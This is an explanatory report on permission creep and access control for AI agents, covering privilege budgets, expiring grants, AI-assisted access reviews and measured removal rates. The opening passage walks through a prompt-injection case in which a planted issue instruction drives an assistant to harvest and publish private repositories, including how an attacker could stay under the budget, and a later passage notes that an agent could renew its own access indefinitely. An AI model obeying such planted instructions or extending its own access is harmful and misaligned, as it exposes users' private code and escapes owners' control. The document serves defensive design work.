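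The second task is an attack, in which one of the issues the assistant is summarising in D contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant requests access to one private repository a minute. Because private code adds sensitive data, the multiplier is 3, and with the surcharge, total budget use rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth repository. The remaining budget is too small for a ninth. While the assistant is still summarising issues, the owner receives a single request, which grows to cover 22 private repositories. Ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the assistant loses access to all eight.

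The assistant tries twice to open a pull request in D, and the ceiling blocks both attempts, the second after the private leases have ended. The ceiling still applies then because the session keeps its properties when a permission expires. An agent that has read private code still has it in its context after its permission to read ends. Parkinson and colleagues assume that the agent's context and memory disappear when the session ends. Many agents keep memory between sessions, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on such agents, notes that deleting an item from the main store can leave it in summaries and other copies. Only 72 of those works deal with authority.

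The budget protects the private code much less well than the ceiling does. The attacker in the example keeps every repository it opens, which uses up the budget quickly. By the same formulas, an attacker that gave each one back after a minute could read about 40 of the 48 before the budget blocked another, and the owner would receive no request until then. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure but not harm, since a disclosure takes seconds. They recommend putting anything irreversible under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

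The ceiling can also restrict legitimate work. The accounts-payable agent described earlier reads strangers' emails and supplier records and creates draft entries in the accounts. If a draft entry counts as a change of state, this agent would break the rule in its first week, even with only the six permissions it needs. The company would have to split the job between two sessions that pass on only cleaned data, or approve an exception for each use.

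The guarantees also cover only the access the issuer grants. If a tool server keeps an old token, the agent's effective authority is greater than what the issuer counts and charges for.

In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed giving intelligence staff tokens to spend on risky access. Later designs added markets and budgets, and their designers worried that people would find the constant decisions a burden and would use up leftover tokens before they expired. Software can compare prices without tiring. But the threat of an audit doesn't deter it and it has no reason of its own to save tokens, so prices change an agent's behaviour only if the agent takes account of them.

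### Do agents respond to visible privilege?

Parkinson and colleagues tested part of this in the labelling experiment mentioned earlier, which ran eight models on the 544-task benchmark. In some runs, each tool's description ended with a label giving its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. In others, the agent was told to prefer low privilege and to retry at the same level after a failure. Some runs used both the labels and the instruction.

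| | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-397B: powerful tool used too early | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B: task done without one | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5: powerful tool used too early | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2.5: task done without one | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2: powerful tool used too early | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
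| GPT-5.2: task done without one | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |

"Too early" means before the agent had tried all three limited tools. With most models, the privilege labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. Labels in the same format that gave each tool's response time had no such effect, so the delay came from the information about privilege, not the extra text.

The instruction to retry may look more effective in this benchmark than it would elsewhere, because a limited tool here always works on the second call, while a tool in a real system may stay broken. Some models also did worse with the labels. Llama-3.1-8B completed 82.0% of the tasks without them and 45.2% with them, largely because it called tools that didn't exist.

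The labels don't need to be perfect. In a smaller test with two models, most of the effect remained even with 30% of the labels replaced by random numbers. This is useful for a company that labels thousands of tools by machine, but it also means agents will follow a wrong label.

The experiment did not set a budget for permissions, make them expire, or weight new permissions more heavily when the agent already held others. It therefore supports the idea that agents notice privilege when they can see it, but does not show whether an enforced budget would make them use less privilege.

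A company can also hide a powerful tool until the agent may use it. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) treat making a tool visible as a temporary grant of authority. An agent summarising an email doesn't see the tool for sending one. That tool appears only when the task requires it and a trusted step has been completed, such as the user confirming the recipient. In their controlled tests, which included seven hosted models, this stopped planted instructions from triggering the hidden tools. The protection failed when the planted text could forge the confirmation, and it doesn't cover misuse of a tool after the agent has legitimately received it.

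### Objections to expiring access

Expiry may only move the rubber-stamping from the review to the prompt, where users of one coding agent approved 93% of requests. This is a serious objection to relying on prompts to stop attacks, because a user who approves everything will also approve a request caused by a planted instruction. The objection is much weaker for ordinary creep. The general assistant needs to write to a code repository on two days out of 90. If each grant lasts a day, the assistant holds the permission for two days instead of 90, even if its user approves every request. An envelope also reduces the number of prompts, because the agent doesn't have to ask for anything that the owner has allowed in advance and the budget can cover. Parkinson and colleagues want the remaining requests to reach the owner in batches, with an explanation that the issuer writes from its own records,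 because a malicious instruction could control the agent's explanation.

Renewal can become automatic too. A sponsor with 200 expiring grants may extend them all, or write a script that does. Microsoft lets agents request access packages for themselves, and if the policy needs no approver, an agent could keep its access indefinitely without anyone noticing. Renewing only the permissions that the agent has used would help, but it would lead to the same errors as any other removal based on use. A company could also limit the number of renewals, so that if people keep extending a permission, the owner eventually has to make a deliberate decision about whether to grant standing access.

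Expiry will disrupt some work. If a company has 100 agents with five needed permissions each and renews them every 90 days, it has to make about 2,000 renewals a year. If people forget 2% of them, 40 needed permissions lapse. In the telecommunications company's review, reviewers left 3,461 entries undecided. If these were no more likely to be unnecessary than the rest, expiry would have removed about 2,700 needed permissions, even on the experts' high estimate of the excess. Warnings and quick restoration reduce the harm, as does varying the length of the grant, with an hour for releasing payments and perhaps a year for reading an old archive.

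Expiring access is a particular problem for rarely used agents. Under Microsoft's preview policy, the identity of an agent that prepares the year-end accounts would lose access after 90 idle days, nine months before the agent's next run. The 455-day deletion period does give staff about three months to notice a missed yearly run. However, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a sponsor can't re-enable a disabled agent and needs an owner or administrator to do it.

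Many systems can't issue short grants. GitHub can give an application a token that expires after an hour and works only for named repositories, but for a 20-minute lease the company would have to revoke the token early or put its own program between the agent and GitHub. Older systems may offer only a password or a permanent key. The company can keep that credential in a program that acts for the agent until the lease ends. The program then holds the standing access, which is an improvement only if the agent can't reach the credential. Okta recommends removing standing access but concedes that removing it completely may require changes to a company's architecture and may have to happen gradually.

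Companies tend to grant temporary access and rely on someone to remember to revoke it. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

Auditors may still want a person's dated signature. If a person renews a 90-day grant each time it expires, auditors get a signature four times a year, along with the reason for the extension. That is arguably better evidence than a long list that a manager approved in one sitting. *Control 2.26*, an unofficial guide for financial firms that use Microsoft's agents, requires a named sponsor to attest that the business still needs the agent. Nobody can sign thousands of one-hour grants, so a person would have to sign off the baseline and the envelope on a fixed date instead. That seems to fit DORA, which requires firms to withdraw access promptly and to update access rights at set intervals. For user accounts,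 however, PCI DSS requires a review at least every six months, and an expired grant isn't a review. A company under that standard will probably need both expiring grants and scheduled reviews for the accounts that its assistants share with employees.

### Reviews in which software recommends or decides

Software can also do part of the reviewer's job. It already gathers the data, and fixed rules can automatically remove access in clear cases, such as when an agent has been inactive for months. A newer idea is to have an AI system advise on cases that need judgment.

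Microsoft's Access Review Agent is the best-documented attempt. Bawa (2025) announced its public preview in September 2025 in *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance*. Microsoft described access reviews as "often a checkbox exercise" and promised to show reviewers where they needed to act. It withdrew the preview on 27 March 2026, citing customer feedback, and said it would not make the agent generally available. It hopes to build what it learned into its ordinary access reviews.

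According to Microsoft, a fixed scoring method in this product, not the language model, recommended approval or denial. The recommendation depended on whether the user had signed in, whether they still worked for the company or had recently changed jobs, how closely they were connected to others with the same access, and what earlier reviewers had decided. The language model turned these signals into a short justification and answered the reviewer's questions in a chat. The reviewer made the final decision.

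This design makes the recommendation repeatable, but a fluent justification adds no evidence to the underlying score and may make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Using earlier decisions as a signal is also risky when reviewers approve nearly everything, because a careless approval then counts in favour of approving the access again. Several of the signals, such as employment status, don't apply to AI agents.

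The product also had a limit of 35 decisions per review, so the telecommunications company would have had to split its 71,464 entries into more than 2,000 reviews. It didn't support the administrative roles in Microsoft's cloud and identity systems, where a mistaken approval does the most damage.

Microsoft published no figures on how often the recommendations were right, and there is little independent evidence on AI reviewers. The closest evidence is that language models made mistakes when labelling the privilege of tools and when writing the AuthBench permission policies, as described earlier. Neither result measures whether a model can identify existing permissions that are no longer needed. That judgment depends on facts about the company that the model may not have.

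A single accuracy figure from a vendor would not be enough to decide whether software should remove access. Suppose the software correctly identifies 80% of excess permissions and 90% of needed ones. In a list of 1,000 entries with 22.8% excess, it recommends removing about 260, and 70% of those recommendations are right. If only 5% are excess, it recommends removing 135, and only 30% are right. A company therefore needs both error rates and an estimate of its own share of excess permissions before it lets software remove access. It can get them by adding entries whose right answer it knows, and comparing the results of reviewers alone, software alone and the two together.

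The comparison with reviewers alone matters because a person who confirms recommendations may add little. In the marketing-department experiment, preselected answers made reviewers faster but did not measurably improve quality. An attacker could also manipulate an AI adviser that reads an agent's logs or description of itself, by planting text there in favor of keeping the access. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat any AI adviser as potentially hostile, and the issuer in their design enforces its limits whatever the adviser recommends.

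The human reviewer decides what can't be determined from records: whether the company still wants the agent to do this job, whether the agent will need a permission for work that hasn't started, and whether the benefit of a dangerous combination of permissions justifies the risk. There are far fewer of these questions than entries on an entitlement list. Software can prepare the questions for the reviewer, and it can safely remove access by itself where the facts are clear and a permission can be restored quickly.

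## How often unused permissions are actually removed

A decision to remove a permission takes effect only when the permission is deleted from the system that enforces it, and the effect doesn't last if somebody grants the permission again a week later. To measure how often companies remove unused permissions, somebody would have to select a set of unused permissions on a fixed date and track them for months.

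### Four rates that multiply

Starting from all the permissions that are unused on that date, there are four rates to measure:

- the share that software or a reviewer flags
- the share of flagged permissions that somebody approves for removal
- the share of approved removals that someone carries out in the target system
- the share of removed permissions that are still absent some months later

Suppose these rates are 80%, 50%, 90% and 90%. The numbers are invented, but none of them looks absurd. The share of unused permissions that the company gets rid of for good is:

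0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.32

Out of 1,000 unused permissions, the software flags 800, the owners approve removing 400, administrators remove 360, and 324 of those are still gone months later. The company could truthfully report that it completes 90% of approved removals, although about two thirds of its unused permissions remain in place.

The lowest rate, approval, matters most. If the company raised the other three rates to 100% and left approval at 50%, it would remove 50% of its unused permissions. Raising approval alone to 75% would remove almost as many, 49%.

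Counting deleted entries is not enough for the third rate, because some entries are redundant and deleting them doesn't reduce the agent's access. *Aletheia* (2026), a removal test for the permission rules of coding agents, handles this well by treating a permission as unnecessary only if the task succeeds both with and without it and removing it reduces the agent's total access.

The share of removed permissions that stay removed shouldn't be 100%, because agents turn out to need some of them, and those should be restored. Other permissions come back because an administrator reapplies an old template, which starts permission creep again. A company has to record the reason for each restoration to tell these cases apart.

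Most published numbers cover at most one point in this chain. For example, the 1.2% revocation rate at the telecommunications company measures reviewers' decisions.

### The 1% figure and its successors

Parkinson and colleagues report that 1% of permissions are used and that 99.8% of GitHub workflows are over-privileged, but these figures describe a single moment and don't measure how often unused permissions are removed. A company that removes 300 unused permissions and grants 300 new ones that also go unused has as many unused permissions as if it had done nothing.

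The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments covering AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. Microsoft doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. It found that over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days, but it gives no time window for the 1%.

The figure also depends heavily on administrators. More than half of the identities were "super admins" with access to every permission, and the three clouds had over 40,000 permissions in total. Even an administrator who used 400 of them would have used only 1%. Much of the unused 99% therefore probably comes from blanket administrator roles. A company could remove tens of thousands of unused permissions by replacing a single role, so a removal rate should count grants as well as individual permissions.

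Microsoft had published a first report two years earlier, Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021), and followed up with Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024). Together they look like a series:

| Report | Permissions used | Inactive workload identities | Sample |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Under 5%, for more than 90% of identities | over 40% | Over 150 organisations |
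| Microsoft, 2023 | 1% | over 80% | Over 500 risk assessments |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 2% | 40% | 209 million identities at customers of one product |

Workload identities belong to software, so they would include agents. Each report used a different sample, and the first report's usage figure is a different statistic from the other two. The rise from 1% to 2% means the unused share fell from 99% to 98%, which could be mostly rounding.

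Microsoft credits its permissions software for a drop in the share of workload identities that are inactive, from 80% to 40%, but doesn't report how many identities its customers deleted. If deletion alone caused the drop, customers must have deleted about five in six of their inactive identities. If they deleted nothing, the number of active identities must have grown sixfold. A different mix of customers could also explain much of the change, especially since the 2021 figure was already about 40%.

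It does report that customers who had used the product since 2022 improved their Permissions Creep Index by 21 points. This figure at least tracks the same customers over time, but the index combines unused permissions with access to high-risk resources, so the points can't be converted into a number of removals. Customers who keep a product for two years are also probably more diligent than most.

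Sysdig, another vendor, reported the opposite trend at around the same time, with 90% of granted permissions unused in its 2023 report and 98% a year later. Neither series is good evidence of whether the number of unused permissions is growing or shrinking across the industry.

The newest comparable figure is in Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, which covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications. Workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days. In most applications, only four in 100 workers took any action, and those who did used 17% of their permissions there. Much of the excess therefore seems to be access to applications that people never open, which is easier to remove than a few unused permissions inside a role that somebody uses every day. Oso sells access-control software for agents, but its data is about people. Oso notes that the companies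 in its sample already invest in managing access, so unused permissions may be more common at other companies.

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) uses program code to work out which permissions an application needs, which avoids the problem of rare use. The study covered 789 applications from public repositories that run on AWS's serverless platform, where many agents also run. The applications had 418.75 permissions on average and needed 1.55, but 52.3% of them had no excess permissions. The average is high because some developers use wildcards, which grant every action in a service, or in all services, with one character. In applications where one policy covered all functions, the functions had about 96 times as many permissions as they needed, compared with 3.6 times where each function had its own policy.

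### The 99.8% figure, and the same workflows two years later

The GitHub figure comes from Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*. They collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories active between 2019 and July 2021. By default, a workflow could write to its repository. Developers could restrict this by adding a permissions field, but only 900 workflows (0.2%) had one. Koishybayev and colleagues counted the rest as over-privileged.

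The 99.8% is the share of workflows in which developers left a default setting alone. The researchers argue, reasonably, that automated builds and tests mostly don't need to change code, but they didn't check what each workflow needed. They found repositories by looking for events created by the account that workflows act under, so in each repository some workflow had probably opened a pull request, pushed a change or done something similar. At least a few of the "over-privileged" workflows must therefore have needed write access.

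Later studies use other definitions. *Granite* (2025) looks at jobs, the parts that make up a workflow, and counts a job as over-privileged if any step in it receives a permission that only another step needs. By that standard, a job can be over-privileged even when it uses every permission it has. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows had no permissions field. The difference between this figure and 99.8% does not measure progress, because the two studies looked at different workflows.

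Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, did compare like with like. They examined the same 18,938 workflows in December 2022 and September 2024:

| | December 2022 | September 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No permissions specified | 84.7% | 74.9% |
| Specified for the whole workflow | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| Specified for individual jobs | 6.3% | 9.5% |

The number of workflows without a permissions field fell from 16,036 to 14,192, a net drop of 11.5% in 21 months. If every added field had removed an excess permission, the removal rate would be about 1.7% a quarter, lower than the 5% in the earlier model.

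The real rate could be lower or higher. A developer can add the field and still grant write access, which removes nothing. But a repository's owner can also make read-only access the default, so a workflow without the field may be safe. Huang and Lin also left out workflows that no longer existed in 2024, and deleting a workflow removes all its permissions. They chose popular, active projects, whose developers probably pay more attention to security than most. Still, this slow rate is the closest thing to a measured removal rate for permissions held by software.

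### Old keys

Credentials are easier to track over time than permissions because every key has a creation date. *State of Cloud Security* (2026), by the monitoring company Datadog, uses data from thousands of its customers. Among AWS user accounts with an active access key, the share with a key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. For Google Cloud service accounts, the share rose from about 17% to 29%. For applications in Microsoft's identity system, it fell from a peak of about 17% in 2024 to about 13%.

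The share of keys more than three years old is better evidence than a usage percentage, because a key only gets that old if nobody removes it. But the share can rise even while companies improve. If a company moves its staff to single sign-on and creates no new keys, its remaining keys get older every year. Something like this may be happening, since the share of organisations whose people reach the AWS console only through single sign-on or similar methods rose from 55% in 2024 to 63% in 2026.

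Many of the old keys are also idle. According to the 2024 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, 60% of these AWS accounts had a key more than a year old, and over half of those accounts had credentials that nobody had used for 90 days. The share with a key that old was 59% a year later (Datadog, 2025). Idle keys are among the easiest things for software to detect, so most failures to remove them may well happen after detection, when someone has to decide to delete the key and then do it.

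### Between the warning and the removal

AWS, Google and Microsoft can track how many unused permissions their tools report and how many of those their customers remove. None of them regularly publishes these numbers, so there is no public figure for how often customers follow their recommendations.

Koishybayev and colleagues studied a related problem, and their results are a rough substitute for data on permission removal. They notified the owners of 333 repositories that a workflow file might contain an exposed password or other secret. Only 11 owners, or 3%, confirmed an accidental leak and fixed it. Most didn't answer, and some had exposed the value on purpose because a tool they used required it. The 3% figure can't be applied to companies, because a stranger's warning to a volunteer project is easier to ignore than a finding from a company's own security team. But an exposed password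 is also more alarming than an unused permission. Huang and Lin sent about 40 reports and say that some developers changed their workflows in response, but don't say how many.

Interviews with app developers suggest why people rarely remove permissions. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), developers had several reasons to add permissions but rarely one to remove them, and some feared that removing a permission would crash a working app. The owner of a working agent likewise has little reason to remove a permission and could break the agent by doing so.

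Audits of public bodies could help show how often access is actually removed when it should be. By comparing the dates employees left with the dates their accounts were closed, an auditor can calculate how many removals were late or never happened. Auditors report such failures, but mostly for the accounts of people who have left. Permissions that a reviewer has decided to revoke from current employees are a separate case, and their removal may be slower because only the reviewer's decision prompts it. Auditors also tend to look where they expect problems, so their findings can't simply be averaged into a general rate.

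### Platforms that remove access by themselves

Some platforms remove unused permissions without an approval step. Android automatically revokes the permissions a user granted to an app if nobody opens it for an extended period. In *What's new in Android Privacy*, N-Marandi (2021) reported that Android had done this for 8.5 million apps in the previous 14 days, presumably counting the copy on each phone separately. This was about 600,000 a day, when the feature worked only on newer phones. Google began extending it to Android versions 6 to 10 in December 2021 and let users switch it off for specific apps (Android Developers Blog, 2021).

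No access review comes near this volume, but Google didn't say how many unused apps there were in total, how many users had switched the feature off, or how many granted the permissions again. The last figure would be especially useful because it would show how often removing permissions for lack of use takes away something people still want.

Android's mistakes are easy to correct because a user who opens a forgotten app can grant the permission again, but an agent that loses a permission while running overnight has no user available to restore it.

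GitHub similarly deletes personal access tokens that nobody has used for a year. This removes abandoned tokens but not broad ones in daily use, such as the coding assistant's. Android has the same limitation, because an app that is opened every day keeps permissions it never uses. Both platforms check whether the holder is active, which is much easier than checking each permission.

Microsoft has published the largest removal counts for a single company, from a clean-up of its own systems. Its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) lists 730,000 unused apps and 5.75 million inactive tenants (separate customer-style environments in its cloud) as removed. Microsoft had removed another 550,000 tenants by April 2025. *Securing our future* (2026) gives a July 2026 figure of 1.4 million unused apps removed and reports that Microsoft revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources.

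These are real removals, and the second count of apps is nearly twice the first. If it is cumulative, Microsoft removed about 670,000 more apps in the 22 months after the initial clean-up, so either the first round missed many unused apps or many more fell out of use afterwards. We can't tell which, or whether the number of unused apps is falling, without the total at each date. Microsoft also hasn't published how many apps it had to restore. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*, an interview with its security leaders, distinguishes "getting green" from "staying green", so the company is evidently aware of the problem.

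Outsiders can sometimes observe both the addition and the removal of permissions. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (2016) compared the permissions that apps requested over time. Developers added and removed permission to write to the calendar more often than any other, and it accounted for about 18% of removals. Some apps gained a permission and lost it again soon afterwards, which a single snapshot before or after would have missed. The study takes this as a sign that developers had requested too much and corrected it.

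### What is known about agents

Nobody has published a removal rate for AI agents. The available numbers describe what agents could do. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that in 18% of organisations, AWS's AI services could take on at least one role with seriously excessive permissions. A company could fix nine out of ten such roles and still be counted in the 18%.

Datadog found that nearly half of the organisations using Gemini models through Google's cloud have long-lived keys for them, and that 97% of those using Microsoft's equivalent service keep the long-lived keys it creates by default. These keys only let a program call a model, and don't determine what an agent can do in other systems. But if companies treat them as they have treated AWS keys, many will still work in three years.

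Agents should be easier to study than employees because some developers keep their coding agents' permission settings in public repositories. Researchers could repeat Huang and Lin's comparison on those files and see when someone added or removed a rule and whether it came back. They could then use a method like Aletheia's to test which remaining rules the agent needs. This would cover only coding agents, and only the permissions in those files.

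For everything else, companies would have to publish their own data. A useful series would contain the following:

| What to publish | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of unused permissions on a fixed date, with the observation window and number of agents | The total that is missing from Google's and Microsoft's removal counts |
| How many of these the company flagged, approved for removal and removed, with dates | Where the losses occur and how long removal takes |
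| How many removals a test of the agent's actual access confirmed | Whether the agent still had another route |
| How many permissions were back after three and twelve months, and why | Mistaken removals and renewed creep |
| How many disappeared because the company retired the agent | How much of the decline had nothing to do with right-sizing |
| How many other permissions fell out of use in the meantime | Whether removal keeps up with creep |

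The company should publish removal rates separately for dangerous permissions, such as permission to release payments, because a good overall rate could come mainly from removing old read access. It should also count grants alongside permissions, so that replacing one administrator role doesn't look like 40,000 separate removals.

Measuring the removal rate doesn't require a huge study. With 1,000 unused permissions and a true removal rate of 32%, chance would move the result by about three percentage points in either direction. The margin would be wider in practice, because a company often removes several of an agent's permissions together, but a few hundred agents would probably be enough to tell a rate of 30% from one of 5%. Companies that run an identity governance platform already record most of the dates, but they usually don't check the same list again months later.
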